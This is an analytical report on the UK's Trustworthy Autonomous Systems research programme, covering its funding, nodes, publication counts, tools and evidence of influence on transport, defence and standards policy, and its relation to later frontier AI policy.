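# What the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme achieved

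## What the programme was meant to do and what evidence exists to judge it

The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme was a British research programme, run from 2020 to 2024, on machines and software that act with little human supervision. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the agency that distributes much of the government's research money, put about £33 million into it. This paid for a coordinating centre, the TAS Hub, which the University of Southampton ran with the University of Nottingham and King's College London. It also paid for six university research projects, which UKRI called nodes, and later for a few smaller projects on responsibility.

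The idea for the programme came from the Big Ideas initiative of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the part of UKRI that funds computing and robotics. Researchers rather than ministers seem to have proposed the theme, which fits the label "community-led" in King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* (2022). The money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF), which spread £831 million over 34 programmes in two waves, according to the consultancy Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026), commissioned by UKRI. The fund aimed to respond quickly to new opportunities, increase interdisciplinary research, and link research to the needs of government departments. TAS joined in the second wave, in 2019, and the fund's portfolio lists it under all three aims. Its government partners were the Ministry of Defence, the Department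 for Transport, the culture department and the national security side of the Cabinet Office.

### Money, parts and dates

Published totals range from £33 million to £34 million, mostly because of rounding. UKRI put the total at £33 million when it announced the nodes. Research Professional News' *Programme backed by Strategic Priorities Fund aims to ‘address key challenges’* put it at £34 million. More precise figures appear in a later funding call from UKRI (2021), at £33.7 million, and in the evaluation's technical annex, Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) evaluation* (2026), at £33.9 million. Both round to £34 million, or to £33 million if the decimals are dropped. The £0.2 million difference between them remains unexplained.

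In its calls for proposals, UKRI offered only its own share of the costs. Research councils normally pay 80 per cent of a university's estimate of a project's full cost. The Hub call, which the drone trade association reproduced in ARPAS-UK's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, offered up to £11.7 million on those terms, which implies a full cost of about £14.6 million. Southampton won it under Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, who later led a £31 million successor, Responsible AI UK, as The Herald reported. King's College London put down £4 million of the Hub's money for "pump-priming", or small grants to start new projects, so the Hub was a funder as well as a coordinator.

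The nodes were separate projects, each on one property that a trustworthy system ought to have.

| Node | Leader | University |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Helen Hastie | Heriot-Watt |
| Resilience | Radu Calinescu | York |
| Security | Neeraj Suri | Lancaster |
| Functionality | Shane Windsor | Bristol |
| Verifiability | Mohammad Reza Mousavi | Leicester |
| Governance and regulation | Subramanian Ramamoorthy | Edinburgh |

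The original call set aside up to £20.5 million for seven research nodes of about £3 million each, according to My Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes*. The seventh node's topic was responsibility. UKRI funded nodes on the other six topics, though King's College London still referred to seven nodes in April 2022. In February 2021, UKRI opened a separate competition on responsibility, with up to £3 million to be shared among as many as four grants. This was about the budget for one node, so UKRI had probably held back the seventh node's share, though it gave no reason in the new call. It wanted ways to design systems so that people can trace who is responsible for their decisions and failures. One of the winners was a philosophy-led project at Edinburgh, which received just over £559,000, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Project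 to build trust in autonomous machines* (2021).

The programme ran from 2020 to 2024, but some parts ended months before others. The Hub call allowed up to four years from 1 June 2020. The node call allowed 42 months from October 2020, and the responsibility grants ran for 30 months from January 2022, to mid-2024. For the Security node, Lancaster University records dates of 1 November 2020 to 31 October 2024, while Istanbul Technical University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Security* gives an end date of 30 April 2024. The April date is exactly 42 months after the start, so Lancaster's later date looks like a six-month extension of the same grant.

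### Trustworthy and trusted

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama et al., 2022) defines autonomous systems as systems of software, machines and people that can take actions with little or no human supervision. The paper grew out of a workshop at the programme's 2021 general meeting, so it is a fair guide to how TAS researchers used their terms. Under this definition, a delivery drone system includes the operator who can call the drone back and the crew who maintain it. UKRI included a similarly broad range of technology, from software algorithms to robots.

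In the same paper, a system is trustworthy when its design, engineering and operation produce good outcomes and limit harmful ones. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude that people hold towards a system and can gain or lose over time. The founding announcement, the University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, combined the two ideas in what became the programme's motto, that systems should be "trustworthy in principle, and trusted in practice by individuals, society and government".

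Trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other. Ramchurn mentioned virus-tracing apps in that announcement as something that would test people's trust. Such an app could keep no record of where its users go, warn the right people and pass every audit, yet do little good because most of the public doesn't trust it enough to install it. The University of Edinburgh's *Ram Ramamoorthy and colleagues explore specifying for trustworthiness* describes a deep-learning system that interprets data with high accuracy by relying on a shortcut, an irrelevant feature that happens to accompany the right answer. A hospital that saw only the accuracy figure might well trust such a system to read scans, and would discover the error only when the irrelevant feature changed.

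The second case is more dangerous, so public confidence alone is a poor measure of what TAS achieved. At the launch, Nadhim Zahawi, then business minister, valued the programme for "increasing people's confidence" in things like automated cars. UKRI was more careful in its 2021 call, saying that people need to trust these systems and that the systems need to be demonstrably trustworthy. Research that increased trust without showing that the systems deserved it would have met Zahawi's aim but not the programme's.

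### Four tests

UKRI gave the investment three objectives: to build a connected research community across disciplines, to carry out world-leading fundamental research with benefits for real applications, and to provide "advocacy and engagement", which meant a clear single point of contact for regulators, policymakers, businesses and the public. None of these objectives had a numerical target. UKRI required grant holders to report twice a year against non-financial performance metrics from the programme's business case, but the call does not list those metrics. The tests below are therefore an interpretation of the objectives, and the programme never agreed to them in this form.

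The programme promised fundamental research on how to design, verify and validate autonomous systems, and that this work would make adoption easier. Papers are enough to meet the first promise, but the second requires methods or software that people outside the projects use.

The next test is whether TAS built a connected community. A hub with satellites can easily become seven separate projects under one name, so the relevant evidence is work that the parts did together and would have found hard to do apart. Training is also part of this test. The University of Southampton's *Southampton to lead £12 million platform for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) described training the next generation of experts as "a central objective", with a doctoral network and a skills programme under the computer scientist Wendy Hall.

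The programme should be judged on its influence on policy, because engagement was one of its objectives and its fund was meant to serve government departments. Southampton announced that the Hub would help define best practice and assurance processes and help formulate policy. The programme passes this test only if it changed decisions, guidance or standards. Meetings and consultation responses could lead to such changes but do not meet the test themselves.

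The final test, how well the programme's work fits the AI that arrived, relies on hindsight. UKRI designed TAS in 2019, and general-purpose chatbots reached a mass public in late 2022, halfway through the grants. It is fair to ask how well the work carried over, though not to mark the programme down for failing to predict chatbots, because its definition of an autonomous system already included pure software and the fund that paid for the programme existed partly to help British research respond to new developments.

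### The evidence and its limits

Most of what is on record about TAS comes from the people who ran or funded it. Those who ran it produced project websites, presentations and final reports, such as that of the Security node (TAS-S (2024)). In March 2021, when the nodes had been running for about four months, the TAS Hub (2021) told a defence workshop that TAS was the world's largest research programme on trustworthy AI and autonomous systems, with more than 130 researchers and 100 industry partners. Those figures count participants, so they are good evidence of the programme's scale but not of its results.

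The best outside evidence is the Technopolis evaluation of the whole fund, published in April 2026. Technopolis worked with the polling firm Ipsos MORI, the bibliometrics company Science-Metrix and CECAN, a centre for evaluation methods. The team first set out a "theory of change", which described how the fund's money should lead to outputs, then to use of those outputs, then to wider benefits, and looked for evidence at each step. In the final phase it surveyed or interviewed more than 280 people, including 22 government representatives. It also counted the outputs that grant holders reported and the citations of the research in academic papers and policy documents.

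This is a serious evaluation, but it covers a whole fund, and TAS was only 4 per cent of that fund. An average across 34 programmes, from plant disease to quantum sensors, would be almost the same whether TAS had done brilliantly or produced nothing. The 280 people come to about eight per programme. Technopolis wrote long case studies of eight programmes, but not of TAS; the nearest in subject was a programme on the security of internet-connected devices. The evaluation does name TAS, for instance as an influence on the government's Transport AI Action Plan, but in short entries with little explanation of how the evaluators checked them.

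Technopolis had planned to rely on evaluations of the individual programmes. It expected 12 final impact evaluations but had five by the end of April 2025. Only four programmes had put a monetary value on any of their benefits. For TAS, UKRI promised in 2021 to set up a monitoring and evaluation plan and required grant holders to supply the information for it. No evaluation of TAS on its own appears to be public. If UKRI holds one, publishing it would help answer the questions here more than further study of fund-wide averages would.

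The output counts have a different weakness because they are self-reported. They come from Researchfish, the online system in which holders of UK research grants record their publications, policy influence, software and spin-out companies. Grant holders decide what counts as influence and have some reason to be generous, though some leave things out. Technopolis concedes that nobody can say how complete the database is, but argues that gaps should be no worse for this fund than for the rest of UKRI. That argument is reasonable for comparisons between large groups of grants. It is less help with a single entry claiming that a project shaped a policy, which can only be checked by reading the policy document.

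Citations are harder to inflate, but the citation figures leave out papers from the second half of TAS, when a four-year programme usually publishes its main results. Papers collect only about 30 per cent of their citations in the two years after publication, so Technopolis analysed citations only for papers published by the end of 2022. By then the Security node had been working for 26 months and the responsibility projects for 12.

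Even complete records would not show whether a result came from the programme or would have happened anyway, because nobody can observe what would have happened without UKRI's funding for TAS. Technopolis makes the same point about the fund when it discusses research spending, and it had to rely partly on opinion. Of 51 programme advisory board members who answered one survey question, 81 per cent agreed that the fund had met government research priorities that would otherwise have gone unfunded. These members had watched the programmes closely, but they were also judging the value of their own programmes.

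There are particular reasons to be cautious about crediting results to TAS. Technopolis found that the fund's short deadlines pushed bidders towards ideas that were already well developed and "looking for a home". TAS, which had come up through Big Ideas, may well have been one of them, in which case EPSRC might have funded part of it by another route. Some of the researchers had also been working on the subject for years. The University of York, which led the Resilience node, claims that its earlier Assuring Autonomy International Programme had a particularly visible influence on TAS. York has an interest in saying so, but if the claim is even partly right, some of what TAS delivered should be credited to earlier work.

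Across the whole fund, papers from SPF projects score 1.65 on a field-adjusted citation index, against 1.34 for UK papers generally. The same researchers' papers from before they joined the fund score 1.59. They therefore already had most of the lead when they joined, and only the remaining 0.06 could be due to the fund.

Technopolis expected outcomes to appear two to three years after a programme closes, and wider social and economic effects to take up to ten. Researchers publish their last papers after the grant has ended, officials use findings when they next revise a policy, and committees take years to produce a technical standard. On that timetable, the Security node's outcomes should appear between late 2026 and late 2027, but Technopolis carried out its interviews and surveys between March and July 2025, less than a year after the node closed.

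## Papers, tools and people, and whether the parts worked together

Adding up the six nodes' publication lists would overstate the programme's output, because some papers appear on more than one list. For example, the TAS Functionality Node at Bristol and the Security node at Lancaster and Cranfield both list *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*. The paper credits seven research grants, so seven sets of grant holders could fairly report it as theirs. Looking at a single node avoids duplicates between lists, and the Security node's list is detailed enough to check line by line.

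### Publications for the money

In its final report, the Security node (TAS-S) counted 62 publications and 219 citations up to 3 October 2024. Its award was £3,011,796, according to Cranfield University's page on the node. The node therefore produced 20.6 publications per £1 million of its award, with an average of 3.5 citations each.

Technopolis gives comparison figures for grants that started between 2019 and 2022. By December 2025, holders of Strategic Priorities Fund grants had reported 11.47 publications per £1 million, and holders of other UKRI grants had reported 10.95. The node appears to have published at nearly twice the usual rate.

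The 62 include a video about the future of roads, a conference paper listed twice and an article that had not yet come out, so the total needs some trimming. Leaving out papers that the node had only submitted to journals changes little, because most of them are in a separate list. For five more of the 62, the node gave only a preprint, a version put online before peer review. Excluding preprints would be harsh, because one of the five is *On Specifying* itself.

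Another seven papers seem to have little to do with autonomous systems. Three are about routing internet traffic, two about failures in computer clusters, and two about bugs that make software run slowly. They may well have come from other work by the same researchers.

| Count | Publications | Per £1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the node's list | 62 | 20.6 |
| Without the video, the duplicate and the forthcoming article | 59 | 19.6 |
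| Also without the five preprints | 54 | 17.9 |
| Also without the seven papers on other subjects | 47 | 15.6 |
| Strategic Priorities Fund grants, 2019–2022 starts | – | 11.47 |
| Other UKRI grants, 2019–2022 starts | – | 10.95 |

The node stays ahead even on the strictest count, but the comparison is loose. Technopolis relied on what grant holders chose to enter in Researchfish, and about 12 per cent of the fund's research council grants had no outputs entered, which lowers the average. The node had a strong incentive to make its own list complete, but it stopped counting 14 months before Technopolis did. The benchmark also depends heavily on the years chosen. For grants that started between 2018 and 2024, the fund's figure is 11.01 and the figure for other UKRI grants is 14.64, which reverses their order.

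The cost is also debatable, because Cranfield University's *New research network to improve security for autonomous systems* describes a £3.7 million project, including contributions from industry. Dividing the full list by that figure gives 16.8 publications per £1 million. The award is the better figure here, since Technopolis also divided by awards.

Publishing habits vary between academic fields even more than budgets do. Computer scientists write many short conference papers, and two of the node's 62 items are posters. A historian might spend the same money on one book. The fund's average includes both kinds of work, so a computing project should exceed it without being unusually productive.

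The citation figure of 3.5 is even harder to interpret. The most cited paper had 21 citations and some had none. Twenty of the 62 papers are listed under 2024, so they had less than a year to be cited. The figure also can't be compared with the fund's citation score of 1.65, because Technopolis adjusted that score for field. The node appears to have been productive, but these numbers cannot show whether anyone outside the project used the work.

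### How some of the results work

*On Specifying* is about a problem that comes before testing. Engineers can only check a system against a specification, an exact statement of what it should do, and many of the rules people live by are not exact. Abeywickrama et al. use the example of Rule 163 of the Highway Code, under which a driver who has overtaken should return to the left promptly but without cutting in. Learners pick up from an instructor how soon is too soon, but a programmer has to turn the rule into distances and speeds, and the right values depend on what the other drivers do.

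Their other examples include a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. Software that builds a controller automatically from that instruction will report that the task is impossible. The instruction doesn't specify that walls stay still, so the software allows for a wall that moves and hits the robot. Adding that assumption fixes the problem. Such gaps are easy to miss because no manager would think of explaining this to a human worker.

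The paper sets out ten challenges of this kind without solving any of them. How to write such specifications formally was deliberately left for later work. The paper is a useful research agenda, but not a method that outsiders can use.

Three of the same Bristol researchers then worked with the consultancy Frazer-Nash on how to judge a finished system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) proposed a star rating that a buyer could read at a glance. It reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and sorted the qualities found in them into eight groups, from functionality and security to ethics. For each product, regulators, developers and users would choose the qualities that matter and rate the harm a failure could do. Assessors would then test each quality against a standard, using more independent methods where the risk was higher.

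The star rating depends on how varied the evidence is. The lowest rating covers only low-risk products and requires evidence from one method and minimum compliance with the standards. A robot vacuum cleaner might qualify after ordinary testing. The top rating covers any product and requires agreement between at least two different methods, full compliance, and extensive work to match users' trust to what the system can do. A self-driving car might need both a mathematical proof and simulated driving.

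A fault is less likely to escape two methods than one, but both methods can share a mistake. If the proof and the simulation both assume that pedestrians never turn back halfway across a road, they will agree with each other and both be wrong. The paper acknowledges that there is no settled standard for testing qualities such as fairness and cooperation. It calls the scheme a vision and illustrates it with scores for an invented swarm of robots.

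Some of the Security node's technical work is closer to a usable tool. Amazon, Intel and Microsoft use TLA+, a language for specifying systems. To prove that a drone never hits anything, an engineer can look for a boundary that the drone's motion will never cross, then check that no collision is possible inside it. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so that check needs arithmetic with real numbers, but the TLA+ proof software could automate such proofs only for whole numbers. Ovini Gunasekera, a doctoral student at Lancaster, and three colleagues extended it to pass problems with real numbers to an existing solver, and published the work at a NASA conference on formal methods in 2024. Its acceptance shows that reviewers thought the method worked, but is not evidence that any of those companies adopted it.

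The same node's toolkit for ethical, legal and social issues came from about a year of work with National Highways, which runs England's motorways and main A-roads. The researchers held three workshops, interviewed eight staff, ran four focus groups and surveyed 429 members of the organisation's customer panel. Of those surveyed, 57 per cent opposed self-driving vehicles. They worried more about people than about hacking or faulty sensors, and 28 per cent were concerned about how others might use the technology. TAS-S concluded that a security assessment should cover such social threats as well as technical ones.

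Lancaster University's *About TAS-S* describes a card game used in one workshop. Each player gets a card with a value on it, such as security or transparency, and keeps it hidden. Three more cards lie on the table. Players take turns to argue for swapping their own card with one of the three, for discarding it, or for making room for another. The game ends when the group agrees on three values to guide its decisions. It is meant to get players arguing, because some of the values conflict and an organisation's departments seldom discuss them together.

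National Highways staff liked the sessions, and one said that they bypassed the organisation's usual silos. This feedback is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the sessions changed any decision. The finished toolkit was meant to let other organisations run one to three workshops on their own, but TAS-S still listed it as "forthcoming" in October 2024, the month the node closed. The game also predated the programme, since Abeywickrama et al. cite a 2019 paper about it.

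Radu Calinescu, who led the Resilience node, presented a prototype called DAISY (Diagnostic AI System for Robot-Assisted A&E Triage) at the programme's final showcase, with a York colleague and a doctor from York and Scarborough Teaching Hospitals. DAISY was meant to relieve crowded emergency departments and overloaded staff by having a robot and diagnostic software do part of the triage, which is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. The event guide, the TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), describes this aim but gives no patient numbers, error rates or waiting times, and does not name any department that uses the system.

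Whether DAISY improves triage depends on how often it misses urgent cases compared with nurses. A system that shortens the queue but sends one in a hundred heart attack patients back to the waiting room would be worse than the crowding. Until a trial reports that comparison, DAISY counts as a promising collaboration with the NHS but not as an improvement in care.

### People, a company and a conference

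The programme also trained a modest number of researchers. The Security node involved 34 people, including 15 postdoctoral researchers and five doctoral students. Some of its early-career researchers went on to IBM Research, Caterpillar and In-Space Missions. The Resilience node planned for 13 investigators and seven postdoctoral researchers across five universities, according to the University of York (2020).

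Training for people outside the projects was harder to start. The Hub set up a Syllabus Lab to work out what engineers of autonomous systems should learn, and held a workshop in September 2021. Forty experts came to the presentations, but only 14 stayed for the curriculum design session. Naiseh, Bentley and Ramchurn (2022), in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS)*, said this concerned them but noted that other sessions were running at the same time.

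Those who stayed drafted a list of about 20 skills, from teamwork and machine learning to bias detection and an understanding of regulation. They also found it hard to name the core topics of a course without more research. The list is sensible, but much of it would suit any engineer who works with AI. Southampton had called training a central objective. To judge fairly whether the programme met it, we would need to know how many people took the courses and what they did next.

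TAS-S also claims a spin-out company, Mindgard, which works on the security of AI systems and had raised 3 million in venture capital (the node gave no currency). Technopolis found only 12 spin-outs across all the fund's research council grants, so one from a £3 million node would be well above the average. But the node's report has only one line on Mindgard and doesn't identify which of the node's results the company used, so it is unclear how much the grant contributed.

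The programme also started an academic conference, the International Symposium on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. The first took place in 2023 and the second in Texas in September 2024. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, published the papers. Holding the second in the United States suggests that the subject had a research community outside the programme.

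### Six nodes and a jazz quartet

The 26 booths at the programme's showcase, held in London on 5 and 6 March 2024, included projects on subjects as varied as forest pests, oesophageal cancer, smart wheelchairs and robot hands that could pick up paper cranes. Kaspar, a robot that teaches children with autism, came from one of the Hub's small pump-priming grants. Visitors could also hear a jazz quartet with one human member and three AI performers.

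Any assessment of the programme has to consider whether its parts worked together, because UKRI's design risked producing a collection of separate projects. According to My Research Connect, UKRI described the nodes in its call as "separate entities connected to the Hub", though it expected them to collaborate. Each node had its own staff and budget.

A wide range of subjects is, by itself, weak evidence that the programme was fragmented. A robot musician and a drone that looks for diseased trees both have to act sensibly in situations their designers did not foresee, and people have to decide how far to rely on them. If the same method helped with both, the range would be a strength. At least one project at the showcase covered more than one field in this way. *Mind the Gap*, on whether the people responsible for an autonomous system know enough about it and have enough control over it,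 had one booth on healthcare and another on transport.

*On Specifying* is the best evidence of joint work, but that evidence is mixed. Its fifteen authors came from seven universities and included the leaders of three nodes, and it grew out of a meeting that the programme organised. They probably would not have written it without TAS. But six of its ten challenges match the six nodes' themes, one per node, and came from speakers on those themes. Only the other four, such as what to do when safety conflicts with making progress through a crowd, belong to no particular node. The star rating builds on the joint paper, but the people who brought the paper's ideas to it were already at Bristol.

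The parts had more in common in how they did research. The Hub promoted "responsible research and innovation", an approach in which researchers consider whom their work might affect while they can still change it. The approach had a plenary session and a booth at the showcase, the nodes held a joint workshop to compare their experience of it, and TAS-S ran two more workshops for all its own researchers. This gave engineers, lawyers and sociologists some shared habits, but not a shared way to show that a system is safe.

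Joining up the work was the Hub's job in TAS. Technopolis describes an example from the fund's programme on the security of connected devices, where four academics called synthesis fellows worked across the projects, looked for common lessons and passed them to government and industry. They also organised a database of all the research outputs. This kind of work turns separate findings into something outsiders can use, which takes more than bringing people together at panels and showcases.

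France's more centralised programme, Confiance.ai, had about €45 million and aimed to give industry one method for building trustworthy AI and one catalogue of tools to support it. An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer could look up the step she had reached and find a tool for it, or see that there was none. At the TAS showcase, the booths were grouped largely by sector, and she would have had to work out for herself whether the star rating could use a proof from the TLA+ software.

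The French aim suits companies that already know what they want to build. It leaves less room for asking drivers whether they want self-driving cars, or for studying how a child with autism responds to a robot's explanations. UKRI had asked for fundamental research from every discipline, so a broad programme was a reasonable response. The criticism that the work was fragmented is fairest for the programme's last year or so. By then there were enough results to combine, and putting them into one catalogue would have cost little compared with the programme's £33 million.

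## Tracing influence on UK policy, regulation and standards

A claim that research influenced policy can mean very different things. Suppose a researcher thinks delivery robots should slow to walking pace near schools. She might speak at a government workshop or send her idea to an official consultation. The department might then cite her in a report, copy her wording into its guidance, or impose a speed limit it had not planned. These examples show five levels of influence, from weakest to strongest: taking part, submitting evidence, being cited, having text adopted and changing a decision.

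The higher steps of the ladder need stronger evidence. An attendance list shows that a researcher took part, and a footnote shows that the department cited her. Showing that the department adopted her text requires comparing the guidance with earlier drafts, and showing that she changed the decision requires knowing what the department would have done without her. The ladder therefore measures only the influence that documents can prove, and misses cases where an official changes his mind after an unrecorded conversation.

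Only the top two steps would meet the policy test set for the programme, and none of the cases below clearly gets that far.

| Case | Highest step that documents confirm |
|---|---|
| Transport AI Action Plan, 2025 | Cited once, as an example of funded research |
| ISO 39003, a standard on ethics for self-driving vehicles, 2023 | Took part in drafting; the Security node claims adopted text |
| Law Commission consultation on automated vehicles | Submitted evidence |
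| House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapons, 2023 | Submitted evidence |
| Conference with the defence institute RUSI, 2021 | Took part |
| Review of defence policy, 2021 | None; the Hub's researchers published it for policymakers |

### The Transport AI Action Plan

Technopolis reports that information from the TAS Hub helped the Department for Transport develop its 2025 plan for AI. The evaluators base this on interviews, mainly with government officials. They don't identify the official, the information or the part of the plan it shaped.

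The Department for Transport's *Transport Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) mentions the Hub once in 23 pages, as an example of academic work on responsible technology. None of the plan's 23 actions mentions it. The department gives the Hub's budget as £33 million, which was the budget of the whole programme, and links to a UKRI funding announcement rather than to any research.

TAS research would also have fitted the plan's discussion of public attitudes, where the department instead cites research from within government. The department writes that it understands public attitudes to self-driving vehicles well, but that the sector knows less about attitudes to other uses of AI in transport. The Security node had asked National Highways' customer panel about one such use, autonomous machines that build and repair roads, and most of the panel were worried about it.

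The department names Responsible AI UK, the successor to TAS, among its partners for future work on risk assessment and staff secondments. This is weak evidence about the value of TAS, which had closed by then.

The official's account may still be right. Some officials Technopolis interviewed had learned about new topics from the fund's programmes without putting the findings in any policy document. The Department for Transport was also a partner in TAS from the start, so its staff had years to learn from its work. But many interviewees sat on the boards of the programmes they were describing.

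Technopolis has stronger evidence of policy influence for another programme in the same fund. A research project on modern slavery made recommendations about survivors' access to legal advice, and the government then changed its statutory guidance to clarify their right to legal aid. Readers can compare those recommendations with the new guidance, but there is no such pair of texts for TAS.

Technopolis also gives TAS as an example of how the fund changed departments' approach to research, but its evidence is the Hub's partnership with Good Systems, an American research programme. That partnership is between two groups of academics, and the entry includes no example of a department changing its approach.

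### ISO 39003

The Security node (TAS-S) reports that its input went into ISO 39003, an international standard published in July 2023. Lisa Dorn, who studies driver behaviour at Cranfield, served as an expert for BSI, the British standards body, on the committee that wrote it.

The standard covers the ethical questions that designers should consider when they decide how a self-driving vehicle will behave. The contents list in ISO's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023) includes changing lanes, giving way to emergency vehicles and collisions that the vehicle cannot avoid. The standard's scope excludes any requirements for the outcome of an ethical decision (ISO, 2023). A manufacturer could therefore consider whether a car should swerve into a wall to spare a cyclist, decide either way, and still have followed the guidance.

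The standard also applies only to "level 5" vehicles, which can drive themselves anywhere a person could. It doesn't cover the driverless taxis now working in some cities, because they keep to set areas. The standard is voluntary, and according to TAS-S, manufacturers would certify their own compliance. It may still shape how engineers think about these problems.

The claim of influence comes from the node alone. ISO's foreword names only the committee, but ISO forewords don't normally name individual contributors, so Dorn's absence isn't evidence against the claim. More importantly, Dorn's account in the TAS-S report covers each stage of the drafting but doesn't identify any clause that she wrote or changed.

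The dates also make it hard to credit the node's research. The committee began its working drafts in October 2019, about a year before the node started, and finished the ninth draft in January 2022. Dorn's journal papers from the node came out in 2024 and are about electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, whereas a level 5 vehicle needs no driver.

TAS-S writes that the committee invited Dorn "in recognition of her research in the field", so she probably contributed expertise she already had. The grant may have paid for some of her time, which would be useful support for British work on standards, but much less than the node suggests in its summary.

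### Automated vehicle law

The most important policy in the programme's field was the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the law under which Britain will authorise self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport plans to have it fully in force in 2027. The Act grew out of a review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise governments on law reform.

The Hub responded to the third consultation in that review, according to the University of Southampton's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub*, but this does not show that the commissioners acted on its evidence. The consultation opened in December 2020, after two earlier rounds had settled much of the approach. The nodes had barely started by then, so the Hub's evidence must have come mostly from what its researchers already knew.

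TAS findings are more likely to influence the detailed rules under the Act. The Act requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Engineers can't test a vehicle against that phrase until somebody defines it more exactly. Abeywickrama et al. illustrated this problem with the Highway Code's rule on overtaking. If officials used that paper to write the tests, TAS would have a clear influence on the main regulation in its field.

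Southampton lists three more consultation responses from the Hub, on connected and automated transport, the government's plans for data law, and how algorithms can harm competition and consumers. The latest dated item on the page is from 2021, so it is unclear from the list whether the Hub responded to the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

### Defence and the House of Lords

 

In summer 2021 the Hub held a three-day conference on trust in machines with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank. *Trusting Machines?* (Naiseh, Clark et al., 2021) describes it as a forum for academics, policy leaders and industry. A specialist from the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee chaired a panel, and a trainer from Guide Dogs explained how blind people learn to trust their dogs. The head of collaborations at the NHS AI Lab described its plans, so information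 flowed both ways between government and researchers. The conference put TAS researchers in touch with people who could use their work, but the conference report doesn't record any resulting decision.

In November 2021, the Hub published *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a review of defence policy by Juljan Krause, a doctoral researcher at Southampton (Krause, 2021). It examined how the armed forces could come to trust autonomous systems, and how reliance on private companies complicates this. Such a review can help officials, but its publication doesn't show that any used it.

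The evidence to Parliament is easier to confirm. In 2023 a House of Lords committee investigated AI in weapons. It heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). At least two of the witnesses worked on the TAS Hub.

The programme's director, Gopal Ramchurn, gave evidence to a House of Lords committee, although the transcript, *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), lists him only under his university post. He told the committee that people cannot meaningfully control machines that decide in less than a second, and that drone pilots grow complacent when automation handles the routine work. He suggested that a machine might act alone when little is at stake, but need a person's permission when a mistake could be serious.

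The other was Christian Enemark, a Southampton professor of international relations, who gave written and oral evidence. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, he named two sources of funding, the TAS Hub and a European grant for research on the ethics of drone violence, so TAS can claim only part of the credit for his evidence.

Even if the Lords had recommended exactly what Ramchurn proposed, it would be hard to trace the idea to him. Muffy Calder, a computer scientist who appeared beside him, told the committee, "All three of us are talking about the same thing."

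### The fund's policy figures

Grants from the fund that paid for TAS had 1.78 reported influences on policy and practice per £1 million, compared with 0.64 for other UKRI grants that started in the same years, 2019 to 2022. Technopolis also measured how often policy documents cite the fund's papers. On a scale where the UK average is 1, they scored 1.71, compared with 1.20 for UKRI papers generally.

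Neither figure is specific to TAS. If TAS grants had reported no policy influence, the other programmes would have needed to report only about 1.9 instances per £1 million to produce the same average. Of the 665 grants that Technopolis could identify, 185 reported policy influence, with 1,024 instances between them. Technopolis doesn't say how many of those instances came from TAS.

Such counts can also mix different steps of the ladder. Researchers in the fund's AI for Science and Government programme, which was about the size of TAS, reported 80 contributions to policy and practice, of which 37 were public engagement and only 12 were citations.

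The citation score partly reflects who won the grants. Other papers by the same researchers from the same period scored 1.51, which accounts for about three-fifths of the fund's lead over UKRI papers generally. A list of the policy documents that TAS grant holders claim to have influenced would be more useful than either average, because readers could check each claim.

### Why transport stands out

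The most promising signs of TAS influence are in transport, although none proves that TAS changed a decision. In transport, the programme had a government partner that was writing new rules and a road operator willing to spend a year working with researchers. TAS-S also reports that it worked with the Department for Transport on the risks from drones and made a data-sharing agreement with the National Police Chiefs' Council for monitoring drones.

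The programme's research suited the regulation of specific uses of autonomous systems. For example, a regulator can use a method for checking that a drone stays clear of buildings because it knows what the drone is for and what a failure would look like. General AI policy has to cover systems with many uses, so it tends to rely on broad principles such as fairness and transparency. Dozens of groups recommend those principles, which makes them hard to trace to one programme.

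The government also preferred to regulate AI sector by sector. In its 2023 white paper, it asked existing regulators to apply general principles in their own fields and proposed no new AI regulator. Detailed rules for vehicles, medical devices or aircraft would therefore come from the bodies that already oversaw them, which were the most likely users of TAS research.

TAS may have had more influence on defence than public documents show. The Ministry of Defence was also a partner in the programme, but it publishes less than the transport department does about how it chooses and tests its systems.

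## Whether the scope was right once policy turned to frontier AI

TAS researchers mostly studied systems with a known purpose. Abeywickrama et al. took their examples from self-driving vehicles, drones, robot swarms, robots that work beside people, medical AI and emergency response. From 2023 the government's attention moved to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A single model of this kind can draft a contract, write software and discuss medical symptoms.

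| Date | TAS and its successor | Frontier AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | UKRI designs TAS and funds the Hub and nodes | – |
| April 2023 | – | Government announces a £100 million taskforce, later called the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| June 2023 | Government announces £31 million for what became Responsible AI UK | – |
| November 2023 | – | Bletchley Park summit; the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |
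| 2024 | The last TAS grants end | – |
| February 2025 | – | Government renames the institute the AI Security Institute |
| October 2026 | – | Treasury announces an extra £120 million for the institute |

Ministers kept funding the older line of research when they took up frontier AI. According to the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*, the £31 million went to a consortium led by Southampton. This was less than two months after ministers announced the taskforce, and for a time the grant and the taskforce's funding were at least comparable.

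DSIT, the science and technology department, planned to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all. One year of that funding is nearly twice what UKRI spent on the whole of TAS. The extra £120 million is on top of the £240 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).
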